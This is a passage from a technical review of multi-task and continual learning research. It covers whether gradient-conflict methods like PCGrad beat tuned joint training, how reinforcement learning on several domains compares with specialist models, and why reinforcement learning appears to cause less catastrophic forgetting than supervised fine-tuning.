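The method also fails when two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because the projection leaves nothing and training stops. In the one-weight model with targets of +1 and −1, this happens everywhere between the two targets. With PCGrad, the weight would stay wherever it started in that range, while joint training would move it to the compromise at 0. Yu and colleagues argued that random variation between batches of examples makes exact opposition unlikely in practice.

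PCGrad did well in Yu and colleagues' tests. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images that they divided into 20 classification tasks, a shared network with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for independent networks. On three tasks involving indoor scenes, adding PCGrad to an existing method gave the best result on eight of nine measures, although the competing figures came from an earlier paper. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos with 40 yes-or-no attributes to predict, PCGrad's average error was 8.69%, compared with 8.95% for MGDA, an earlier method that looks for a direction that improves every task. They gave no CelebA figure for adding up the losses. They also reported large gains on simulated robot tasks learned by reinforcement learning.

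Many similar methods followed. GradDrop randomly zeroes gradient entries whose signs differ between tasks. IMTL picks a direction at the same angle to every task's gradient. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) introduced CAGrad, which improves the average loss while limiting the damage to the worst-off task. The paper also noted that PCGrad depends heavily on taking the tasks in random order. The order would probably matter less if removing the conflicting part of a gradient were always right.

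### Plain training with better tuning

In 2022, two groups found that these methods had mostly been beating poorly tuned baselines. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, compared the plain sum of the losses with PCGrad, MGDA, IMTL, GradDrop and a method that weights tasks at random. They used standard protections against overfitting, which is fitting the training examples at the expense of performance on new ones. These included weight decay (which pulls the network's weights toward zero), dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and early stopping.

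None of the special methods consistently beat the plain sum of the task losses on pairs of overlapping digits, on CelebA or on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. The confidence intervals overlapped. None did significantly better on the robot tasks either. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum to go through the CelebA data, because it needs a separate gradient for each of the 40 tasks.

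Kurin and colleagues found that, without protection against overfitting, training on the plain sum of the task losses still drove every CelebA task's training loss close to its minimum, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that conflict was blocking training. The special methods delayed overfitting, much as weight decay does. When they changed GradDrop to zero out gradient entries regardless of sign, it did about as well as the original, so its benefit on CelebA probably didn't come from resolving conflicts.

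They also proved that PCGrad is equivalent to reweighting the tasks' losses at each step. In the first example above, PCGrad's sum of (0.8, 1.4) equals 1.5g₁ + 1.4g₂, which is close to an ordinary sum with a higher learning rate. In the example with the longer g₂, the sum is 6g₁ + 1.04g₂. Weighting the first task's loss about six times as heavily as the second's would give a step in the same direction.

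Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested whether fixed weights were enough. They trained models to translate English into French and one other language. For each language pair, they trained 54 models, using nine training mixtures with between 10% and 90% French and six learning rates for each mixture. The results traced a trade-off curve, which gives the lowest loss available on one language for each level of loss on the other.

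For French and Chinese, PCGrad, MGDA and the other special methods only produced results on this curve. Their task weights barely changed in most runs. For French and Romanian, a roughly 30:70 mixture did better on new text in both languages than any special method. Romanian had only about 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French, so avoiding overfitting on Romanian mattered a lot.

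Xin and colleagues chose small models to increase interference, which should have favoured the special methods. Computing a gradient for each task also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. With ordinary training, a network four times as deep ran at about the same speed and performed better on both languages.

Tuning experiments by Xin and colleagues help explain the earlier successes. Researchers often try just three learning rates, each ten times the last. Xin and colleagues found that the choice of those three values caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. Published CelebA errors for the plain sum ranged from 8.7% to 10.0%, a much wider gap than the one between PCGrad and MGDA in the original test. After extensive tuning, they measured errors of 9.23% for the plain sum, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA.

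The two groups disagreed about whether equal task weights are good enough. Kurin and colleagues found them competitive on Cityscapes, even though the segmentation loss was about ten times the depth loss. Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models on the same dataset were trained with less than 20% of the weight on segmentation.

Both results are consistent with some remaining negative transfer. French and Chinese still competed in Xin and colleagues' small models, since improving one along the trade-off curve made the other worse. The choice of mixture determined which language did worse. Searching over mixtures was practical with two languages, but the number of possible mixtures grows very quickly with the number of tasks, so a developer training one model on hundreds of tasks couldn't try them all.

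### Whether conflict predicts harm

Gradient conflict might still have been a useful warning sign, even if PCGrad did not beat a tuned baseline. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ForkMerge* using DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 images in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and quick drawings. Their target task was recognising objects in one style, and the other styles were auxiliary tasks, used only to help the target. Starting from the same partly trained network each time, they took one joint training step and compared the cosine between the target and auxiliary gradients with the change in the target's score on held-out images.

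The relationship between gradient agreement and transfer was weak, and some of the worst negative transfer occurred when the gradients agreed closely. Jiang and colleagues then replaced the auxiliary images with weight decay. Weight decay can conflict with the target task's gradient, but it could still improve performance on held-out images by reducing overfitting. A task that conflicts with the target can also help by reducing overfitting.

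Results from one training step may not hold over thousands of steps, but the full training runs also gave evidence against gradient conflict as the main cause of the damage. Joint training on all six styles with equal weights lowered performance by an average of 9.62% relative to specialists. With PCGrad, the drop was 9.32%. Accuracy on quick drawings fell from 73.0% for a specialist to 50.8% under equal weights and 50.4% with PCGrad. If gradient conflict had caused most of this damage, PCGrad should have recovered much more of the lost performance by removing the conflict.

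Jiang and colleagues proposed instead that an auxiliary task hurts when it makes the training data less like the data on which the target task will be tested. Their method, also called ForkMerge, makes two copies of the network and trains one on the target task alone and the other on the target and auxiliary tasks together. At regular intervals, it averages the two sets of weights in whatever proportion does best on held-out target data, then repeats the process.

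ForkMerge improved on specialists by an average of 2.00%, but it produces a separate model for each target, so it doesn't solve the problem of putting everything into one model. On quick drawings, where the other styles didn't help, it only matched the specialist.

Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) ran a broader test in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* They first compared joint and single-task training at points with equal training loss. In some cases, accuracy on new examples already differed clearly when the loss was more than a million times its final value. So the harm did not come from conflict preventing the network from fitting the training data near the end of training.

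Mueller and colleagues then picked three of the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks as targets: recognising flowers, fish and one group of vehicles. They trained each target alongside randomly chosen sets of 1, 4, 9 or 19 other tasks. Throughout training, they measured the cosine between the target's gradient and the combined gradient of all the tasks.

More conflict was correlated with changes that researchers had linked to poor performance on new data, including greater sharpness, which means that the loss rises more when the weights move slightly. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 for the three targets.

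But conflict didn't predict lower accuracy. Its correlation with test accuracy was 0.18 for flowers and 0.21 for vehicles, neither statistically significant. For fish the correlation was 0.76, and the set of tasks with the most conflict gave the highest accuracy. Mueller and colleagues summarised these results as almost no correlation between conflict and generalisation, but the fish result is a strong correlation in the unexpected direction. That result may partly reflect the number of tasks, because a larger set probably pulls the combined gradient further from the target task's own, and it also supplies more images to learn from.

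Conflict can still do harm despite these results. Its possible benefit depends on overfitting, which is common when a network sees a few thousand images many times. In Xin and colleagues' French and Chinese experiment, the models had so much data that they hardly overfitted, and the two languages still competed. Pretraining a language model on a huge body of text is closer to that experiment, while fine-tuning on a few thousand examples per task may be closer to CIFAR-100.

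### Language models and unequal tasks

All of those experiments predate 2025 and used small networks by today's standards. Xin and colleagues' largest translation model had 187 million weights. Newer work suggests that conflict may be less common in larger language models. *PiKE* (2025), which proposes a way to adjust the data mixture during training, reports that gradient conflicts rarely occur in large-scale language-model training. The tasks' gradients usually point in similar directions or are nearly at right angles. *PiKE* therefore recommends making use of this compatibility instead of computing a separate gradient for every task.

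*PiKE*'s findings may differ from earlier work partly because of how it defines conflict. It counts a conflict when a task's gradient opposes the overall gradient, which includes that task's own contribution. The gradients (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1) would not count because neither opposes their sum, even though they conflict with each other. Gradients at right angles are also weak evidence that tasks are compatible. Random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, and because of curvature, a step that helps one task can still harm another.

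According to a derivation in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026), gradient interference between tasks is significantly larger in supervised fine-tuning than in reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate answers from outside the model, which takes large changes spread over many weights, and the changes for different tasks overlap. This result is compatible with *PiKE*, because interference in supervised fine-tuning can be larger than in reinforcement learning and still be small. Neither finding shows how much of a specialist's skill a jointly trained language model keeps.

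Gradient similarity may also be an unreliable measure of conflict between copies that do different jobs. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) examined tasks that predict properties of molecules. When all the tasks used the same molecules, gradient similarity had a correlation of 0.94 with the observed relationships between tasks. The correlation fell steadily as the tasks shared fewer molecules. With no shared molecules, gradient similarity reflected differences in the chemicals instead of differences in the tasks. A copy that prepares tax returns and a copy that writes poetry almost never see the same input, so the cosine between their gradients may mostly reflect how different their texts are.

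Another explanation emphasizes imbalance more than conflict. *Injecting Imbalance Sensitivity for Multi-Task Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines imbalance as the length of the longest task gradient divided by the length of the shortest. In simple artificial problems, every method tested easily reached the best solution when gradients conflicted but were balanced. When one task counted nine times as much as the other, existing methods failed from at least some starting points.

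Zhou and colleagues also trained on Cityscapes with PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad applied only at certain steps. When they used imbalance as the trigger, each method beat its always-on version at some thresholds. When they used conflict, only MGDA improved, and its always-on version had done worse than plain joint training. These results support their view for two vision tasks but don't establish it for language models. The results also fit the PCGrad examples above, in which conflict raised the first task's loss only after the second gradient became ten times as long.

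Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, found severe negative transfer in a small network. The dataset had 52,388 measurements of electrical resistivity but only 800 of hardness. A model trained only on hardness explained 83% of the variation in hardness, and joint training reduced this to 72%. Joint training with PCGrad raised it to 86%.

Conflict removal may not explain this result, because Kang reported angles of 66 to 75 degrees between the tasks' gradients, and PCGrad leaves gradients less than 90 degrees apart unchanged. PCGrad could still have acted at individual steps where the gradients conflicted, or helped by reducing overfitting. Kang also set the standard joint model's task weights by a simple rule based on the amount of data, so a tuned mixture might have recovered some of the same loss. The hardness test used only 120 samples.

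Researchers have continued to develop ways to resolve conflict between tasks. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) describes this conflict as a structural difficulty of sharing weights, not just a flaw in how people implement joint training. It relies on papers from 2018 and 2020, which predate the comparisons with tuned baselines. *CRLoMTL* (2026), which uses low-rank matrices to resolve conflicts, lists unequal amounts of data and differences in task difficulty as causes of negative transfer, alongside conflicting gradients.

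Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts*, respond to the ForkMerge findings. They call the role of gradient conflict a matter of debate, but point out that Jiang and colleagues studied auxiliary tasks, where only the target's performance counts. They keep the conventional view that conflict is a key cause of negative transfer when every task matters. This is a fair limit on the ForkMerge evidence, but it doesn't apply to the results of Kurin and colleagues or Xin and colleagues, who scored all the tasks.

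Jeong and Yoon accept that removing conflict can cause overfitting. They saw this in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, when they gave each task its own copy of the layers with the most conflict. Their own method keeps the shared vision network and adds small task-specific adjustments to its internal representations. This gives the tasks some separate capacity, whereas PCGrad is meant to find a better compromise within the same weights.

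## Experiments that train reinforcement learning on several domains together

Several groups have trained one language model by reinforcement learning on several domains at once and compared it with specialists in each. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of answers to each problem, typically 8 or 16, and each answer gets a score. A program can score a maths answer by checking it or code by running tests, while a second model, called a reward model, can score a chat reply. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, and some versions divide this difference by the spread of the group's scores. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

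If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer scores 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The advantages in a group always add to zero, and *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* gives this as a reason different tasks interfere less in reinforcement learning. Subtracting the average removes what the answers' gradients have in common, and the remainders for different tasks are nearly at right angles to each other.

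An answer's contribution to the gradient is its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability (the logarithm of the probability the model gives it). Gradient size can therefore differ between domains because the model succeeds at different rates, or because its probabilities are more sensitive to the weights in some domains. Answers also differ in length, since a competition maths problem needs pages of working and a formatting request may need only a few lines. Length affects the compute used in training more directly than it affects gradient size, because many versions of the training algorithm average the loss over the tokens (words or word fragments) in an answer.

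### A joint model that matched its specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares training one model jointly on maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use with training a separate specialist for each domain. All the models started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-weight model, after supervised fine-tuning on 14 million examples. Each specialist then had 400 steps of reinforcement learning, and the joint model had 1,000 steps on a mix of all five datasets. Another model learned from the five specialists by on-policy distillation.

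The table gives scores on nine benchmarks. AIME is a school mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and HLE and GPQA-Diamond contain difficult science questions. IFEval and IFBench test whether a model follows explicit instructions, and BFCL v3 tests whether it calls software tools correctly. The specialist in each row was trained in that row's domain.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist | Joint model | Distilled model |
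|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 56.04 | 77.66 | 81.20 | 80.57 |
| AIME'25 | 51.30 | 70.42 | 73.39 | 74.48 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 55.92 | 65.00 | 63.21 | 63.31 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 52.00 | 58.86 | 56.57 | 58.86 |
| HLE | 5.75 | 6.26 | 7.18 | 7.25 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 42.68 | 53.79 | 53.62 | 55.18 |
| IFEval | 79.48 | 90.94 | 93.53 | 93.90 |
| IFBench | 38.44 | 59.52 | 61.22 | 59.18 |
| BFCL v3 | 50.05 | 59.14 | 60.74 | 61.37 |

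The joint model beat the specialist on six of the nine benchmarks and averaged 61.2, compared with 60.2 for the specialists. It did so with less training in every domain. Each specialist trained on 51,200 problems, counting repeats. If the mixture followed the sizes of the datasets, the joint model trained on about 32,000 maths problems and 15,000 tool-use tasks.

Some domains helped others. The maths specialist scored 58.46 on GPQA-Diamond, well above the science specialist. No specialist from another domain changed the tool-use score by more than 0.6 points, yet the joint model scored higher on tool use than the tool-use specialist. The paper suggests that the other domains help with tool use once the model is also trained on it.

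The differences between the joint and distilled models are too small to rank them, especially since five of the nine benchmarks used only one answer per question. The paper's main results list the distilled model under "Merging", although it was made by distillation rather than by merging weights. In a separate comparison of weight-merging methods, the best method had a mean score of 61.0, close to the joint and distilled models, while plain averaging of the specialists' weights scored 53.7.

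Joint training used 10,051 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or 58.3% of the 17,230 needed to train the specialists and distil them. That saving partly reflects training length, since the five specialists took 2,000 steps in total and the joint model took 1,000. But when the specialists trained for 200 steps each, also 1,000 in total, the merged result averaged 57.0, 4.2 points below the joint model. The compute used per step also varied widely by domain. For the same number of steps and attempts, the coding specialist took 6,404 GPU hours and the science specialist 1,141, because answer lengths and the compute needed for scoring differed.

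A good average can hide losses on particular problems. The joint model did better than the maths specialist on 12 of the 30 problems in AIME'25, worse on 9 and equally well on 9. (These counts come from the paper's scores for individual problems, but its text gives 16 gains and 11 losses.) Success on one problem rose from 5% to 55%, while on another it fell from 81% to 58%. Four problems account for more than the whole net gain, so the joint model did worse on average across the other 26.

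The joint model also became worse at judging its own reasoning, an ability that none of the nine benchmarks measured. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning without the final answer and asked whether it was enough to support a correct answer. The joint model averaged 58.1 on this test, compared with 83.3 before reinforcement learning, 81.0 for the distilled model and at least 77.0 for every specialist. The researchers interpret this as a sign of interference between domains. Longer training may be partly responsible, since the joint model trained for two and a half times as many steps as any specialist. Testing a joint model stopped at 400 steps would have helped separate the two explanations.

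### Joint models that fell short

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *One Step, One Lead* with another 4-billion-weight model, Qwen3-4B. They trained separate copies on mathematics, code, instruction following and open-ended chat, and one copy on all four. The jointly trained copy did clearly worse than the single-domain copies in mathematics, chat and instruction following, with a smaller gap in code.

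Ordinary joint training also did little for a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Its average over the four domains rose from 42.8 to 43.0, and its code score fell from 33.1 to 26.0. Lin and colleagues report no scores for models of this size trained on a single domain, so the drop in code could come from interference or from training settings that didn't suit code.

They attribute the damage to consecutive training steps that partly undo each other, which they call backtracking. For example, one step may make certain tokens less likely in maths answers. The next step, which trains on other problems, may make the same tokens more likely again, so that little of the first change remains.

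Measuring gradient conflict can miss this interference. In a hypothetical model with two weights, one step changes the weights by (1, −0.1) and the next by (0.01, 0.1). The steps are at right angles, so they don't appear to conflict. If a token's log-probability changes by ten times the change in the second weight, however, the first step lowers it by 1 and the second raises it by 1, returning it to its starting value. The interference depends on how strongly the outputs respond to changes in each direction, which the angle between the steps doesn't measure.

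Lin and colleagues quantify backtracking by recording how each token's log-probability changes at one step and at the next. Where it falls and then rises, they multiply the size of the fall by the size of the rise, and they average the results over all tokens. A fall of 0.2 followed by a rise of 0.1 contributes 0.02, while a fall followed by another fall contributes nothing.

They then ran 32 small trials in which Qwen3-4B took one training step on maths and one on chat. They defined damage as how much the chat step lowered the probability of the model's earlier answers to a separate set of maths problems. Backtracking had a rank correlation of 0.40 with damage (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.69). Gradient conflict had a correlation of −0.19, so it was no better a predictor here than in the image experiments of Jiang and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues.

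This is modest evidence for the backtracking account. Each step used only two problems, and the analysis covered 2.5% of the weights. The earlier answers were not necessarily correct, so the model could assign them less probability without getting worse at maths. A chat step that happened to change the maths outputs a lot could also increase both backtracking and damage without one causing the other.

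Their remedy gives one domain extra weight at each step and discourages the model from raising the probability of tokens that the previous step made less likely. It raised the larger model's average to 48.2. On Qwen3-8B-Base it reached 37.4, compared with 35.1 for ordinary joint training, but a penalty for drifting from the original model reached 37.0. As with PCGrad, a simpler method got most of the benefit. The remedy also seems fragile. Without the extra weight for one domain, the average fell to 18.2, lower than before any reinforcement learning, even though ordinary joint training doesn't give any domain extra weight either.

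Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, also found that a jointly trained model fell short of specialists in some domains. They trained it on equal amounts of maths, code, question answering and creative writing. It scored 64.8 in maths and 48.6 in code, while the specialists scored 66.8 and 52.7. The joint model was slightly behind in question answering and slightly ahead in creative writing. It kept about 91% of the specialist's improvement in maths and 82% in code. The whole-model gradients for maths and question answering stayed nearly at right angles throughout, but within individual parts of the network some gradients consistently conflicted and others consistently agreed. These were single training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

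*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial interference between maths, chat and instruction following. Its method removes conflicts separately within each part of the network, and improved on ordinary joint training by 4.3 points on Llama models and 4.5 on Qwen models. But when Lin and colleagues tested the method, it beat ordinary joint training on the 30-billion-weight model and did worse on the 8-billion-weight one.

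### Large gradients without more learning

A domain can also dominate joint training just because its gradients are large. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 3 to 7 billion weights on equal numbers of problems from code, general maths, financial questions and a number puzzle. In the 7-billion-weight model, the code gradient was up to almost 4 times as long as the maths gradient, or 15 times in squared length. Yet code had one of the smallest improvements in training score. In a second mixture of only maths tasks, the squared length of the basic arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the other tasks, even after the model had almost stopped improving at arithmetic.

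None of advantage size, success rate or answer length explained the imbalance. Arithmetic had the shortest problems and the largest gradients. Within a single task, larger advantages went with larger gradients, but this relationship did not hold across tasks.

Differences in curvature may explain why some tasks have larger gradients than others. For a simple loss of ½λw², where λ is the curvature, the squared gradient is λ²w², or 2λ times the remaining loss. Two tasks with the same remaining loss can therefore have squared gradients that differ by a factor of 33 if their curvatures differ by that factor. Wu, Samanta and colleagues make a more general version of this argument, though they didn't measure the curvature of their tasks.

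They also tried choosing more problems from tasks with larger gradients, which should have helped if gradient size indicated how much the model could learn. Instead, it lowered the average score in five of six comparisons. On the 7-billion-weight model, the number puzzle score fell from 59% to 53%, while the code score rose only from 49.2% to 50.7%. This shows that gradient size is a poor guide to where practice is useful. The experiment doesn't show how much harm the original imbalance did, because they trained neither a model with equalised gradients nor specialists for comparison.

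### Why the studies disagree

The choice of domains explains some of the disagreement. All five domains in *To Mix or To Merge* have answers that a program or an answer key can check, and three of them involve long reasoning. Lin and colleagues included open-ended chat, which a reward model scored. But chat doesn't always conflict with maths. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), joint training on both under a single reward model kept the gains in maths and most of the gains in chat. Ding and colleagues' joint model did worse in maths and code but did well in creative writing, its most open-ended domain.

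Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, provide a useful comparison with *To Mix or To Merge* because they used the same five domains and the same datasets for coding, instruction following and tool use. They started from two models already trained to follow instructions, with 4 and 8 billion weights. The 8-billion-weight joint model beat the maths specialist by 6.5 and 7.3 points on two years of AIME. But on IFBench, the joint models trailed the specialists by 9.2 points at the smaller size and 4.9 at the larger.

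Wu, Yang and colleagues attribute the IFBench shortfall mainly to the joint model training on fewer instruction-following problems than the specialist. These problems made up 19% of the mixture, so the joint model saw about 19,500 of them over 800 steps, roughly half as many as the specialist. When the researchers plotted scores against the number of instruction-following problems seen, the joint model closely tracked the specialist, as in the invented legal example. Maths improved even though the joint model saw fewer maths problems, because training on science and code helped.

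Yet the joint model in *To Mix or To Merge* also had about half the specialist's training in instruction following, and it scored higher than the specialist on IFBench. One likely reason is that training had progressed further. The learning rate was twice as high and the joint model was trained on about 24,000 instruction-following problems, so both it and the specialist may have been closer to the point where more training adds little. A shortfall after a fixed number of steps can therefore be a sign of unfinished training. The same caution applies to Lin and colleagues' comparison, because a model trained equally on four domains has had only a quarter of each specialist's training in its domain after the same number of steps.

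How training on one domain affects another depends on the starting checkpoint, even when the data stay the same, so a developer can't look up the effect before training. When Wu, Yang and colleagues trained only on instruction following, the tool-use score fell by 9.8 points for their smaller model but only 0.9 for their larger one. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training only on instruction following raised the tool-use score by 0.5 points.

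The baseline also differs across studies. *To Mix or To Merge* stopped every specialist after 400 steps, whereas Ding and colleagues trained each one until it stopped improving and kept its best version. A joint model is more likely to fall short of a stronger specialist. Comparing a joint model with another way of combining skills does not measure interference. *MOPD* (2026), for example, reports that joint training on Qwen3-30B-A3B trailed distillation by 5.5 points, which shows that distillation worked better there but does not show that the domains harmed one another.

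### From five domains to thousands

These experiments show that reinforcement learning on several domains can, but does not always, produce a model about as good as the specialists. The experiments are small, partly because of the cost of computing power. *CARE-RL* (2026), which proposes another way to reduce conflict, covers three domains and models of up to 7 billion weights because its computing power was limited.

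Five domains form 10 pairs, but a thousand kinds of work form almost 500,000, too many for researchers to test each for interference. At a batch size of 128 problems, each training step would leave out most of the thousand. If Lin and colleagues are right about backtracking, the model would then have to retain what it had learned about one kind of work through many steps on others before practising it again. Giving each kind of work the 15,000 problems that tool use received in *To Mix or To Merge* would take about 117,000 such steps. A large collective might well have that much experience and computing power, but no experiment here tests whether the model would retain what it had learned.

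The five domains are also general skills that the starting models already had to some degree. Wu, Yang and colleagues gave their smaller models 32 attempts at each AIME problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. By that measure, the joint model was no better than the model before training. Joint training had mainly made the model more likely to find solutions it could already reach on its first attempt instead of a later one. It also did no measurable harm to factual recall or to reasoning over long documents, neither of which was in the training mixture. A copy that learns a client's unwritten procedures has to store something the starting model lacks, so success at combining five familiar skills is weak evidence about storing thousands of such lessons.

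## Experiments that train tasks one after another

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add. The network first learned the 17 sums of single digits that include a 1, until it got them all right, and then trained on the 17 that include a 2. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. At first the network even got 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 wrong, although they belonged to both sets.

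The two sets of sums don't contradict each other, so the order of training caused the forgetting. McCloskey and Cohen confirmed this with lists of paired words. The network learned two lists easily when it trained on both together, but forgot the first when it trained on the second afterwards, even though the input showed which list was being tested. After an amount of practice on the second list that leaves people remembering about half of the first, the network got almost none of the first list right.

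French traced catastrophic forgetting to the same shared weights that let a network generalise. Many early remedies reduced the overlap between the internal representations of different inputs, but this sometimes made generalisation worse. In 1993, McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic forgetting disappeared if a network had first trained on a random sample from a domain with a lot of regular structure. This result is more encouraging for today's pretrained models.

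Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. After each task, developers estimate each weight's importance, F, from how strongly the model's output probabilities on that task respond to changes in that weight. Later training adds a penalty proportional to F times the square of how far the weight has moved, which steers new learning towards the less important weights. F estimates the curvature of the loss for each weight separately, so it misses harm that comes from moving several weights together.

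Replay, the other classic remedy, requires the earlier training data, which developers who build on someone else's model rarely have. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) replaced the missing pretraining data with text from a similar open collection of web pages and penalised KL divergence from the starting model. Without these protections, supervised fine-tuning with LoRA could severely damage the general abilities of Qwen models, even though LoRA's extra weights amounted to less than 0.5% of the model. Using both protections almost eliminated the damage. Adding one replay example for every new example doubles the training compute.

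### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both reach the same performance on a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on maths, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a success-or-failure reward and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

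Training settings affect both learning and forgetting, so Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could each reach. They measured the language models' old skills with six benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge and coding. As performance on the new task improved, these scores barely changed with reinforcement learning but dropped substantially with supervised fine-tuning. When the new task was maths, even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a large drop in the old scores.

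The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model, measured on the new task. This was tested thoroughly on a small network that classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The network was trained further on the digits alone, with any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one, and then tested again on the clothing. A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across both training methods, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In the language models, the same kind of curve for KL divergence explained 71%.

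Many models can solve a task like this one perfectly. Suppose the starting network is given a 4 and assigns a probability of 40% to "4", 20% to "8" and 40% to the odd digits. It could become fully accurate by dropping the odd digits and keeping the other two in proportion, at 67% and 33%. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones would be 0.51. If a teacher's labels were always "8", the network would also become fully accurate, but with a KL divergence of 1.61.

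Reinforcement learning tends towards solutions closer to the starting model because it strengthens answers that the model already gives. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to match the labels, even if that moves it far from where it started. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that the basic form of reinforcement learning converges to the perfect solution nearest the starting model, although the proof assumes a simpler set of possible models than a neural network provides.

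Their other experiments suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the training algorithm. When they computed the labels that would keep KL divergence as low as possible, supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On the science questions, training the model only on its own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. A method that used good and bad answers written by others caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

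### Whether KL divergence is a reliable warning

The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting has not held in every experiment. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured it in two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. More KL divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each correlation came from only six runs, so either pattern could be partly due to chance.

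*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier experiments were too easy. Some used datasets two to seven years older than the model, so the model may have seen similar material in pretraining. Luo and colleagues chose five visual reasoning tasks released between May and October 2025, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. When they trained models on these tasks in turn, reinforcement learning also caused catastrophic forgetting.

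They argue that developers should measure KL divergence on the old tasks, because a model's behavior can change little on new tasks but greatly on old ones. They prove that the average score on an old task can fall by at most B√(HD/2), where B is the range of possible scores, H is the maximum number of tokens in an answer, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task. For answers of up to 1,000 tokens with scores from 0 to 1, D must be at most 0.00002 to guarantee a loss of no more than 10 percentage points. That limit is too strict to be of much use for long reasoning, but the formula does show that the divergence should be measured on data from the old tasks.

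Even on old tasks, a large KL divergence need not mean much forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compared a supervised model with one that had further reinforcement learning. The second model was further from the base model in KL divergence but kept more of its old skills. It also used about 68% of the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the base model had relied on for science questions, compared with 52% for the supervised model. But each model relied on about half of its heads, so even random selection would have produced overlaps of about 51% and 46%, respectively. The experiment also covered only one 3-billion-weight model, and the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model instead of the base.

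### Four reasoning tasks in turn

*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* compares training on maths, science, logic and code in stages with training on all four jointly. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after each procedure. All these runs used LoRA.

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 83.1 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| Joint, supervised | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
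| In stages, supervised | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Joint, reinforcement learning | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| In stages, reinforcement learning | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

The paper reports that, in the staged experiments, supervised training lowered scores by an average of 23.1% relative to the base model, and reinforcement learning raised them by an average of 24.9%. Each figure is the average of four relative changes. Logic, which fell by 71%, accounts for about three quarters of the supervised decline. In percentage points, the average loss and the average gain are both about 8.

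The contrast between supervised and reinforcement learning also held without LoRA and in larger models. When all the weights were trained, staged supervised models ended 8.3 points below the base model across six benchmarks at 1.5 billion weights, and 11.7 points below it at 7 billion. Models trained by staged reinforcement learning ended 10.2 and 7.5 points above it. At both sizes, they also beat the reinforcement learning specialists on five of the six benchmarks, so there was little sign of negative transfer.

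To explain the difference, the researchers compared how training on each task alone changed the weights. The average length of the change was about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for supervised training, which is roughly 250 times as long. The cosine between changes for different tasks was around 0.00001 in reinforcement learning. In supervised training, its absolute value ranged from about 0.1 to nearly 1, and some changes pointed in opposite directions.

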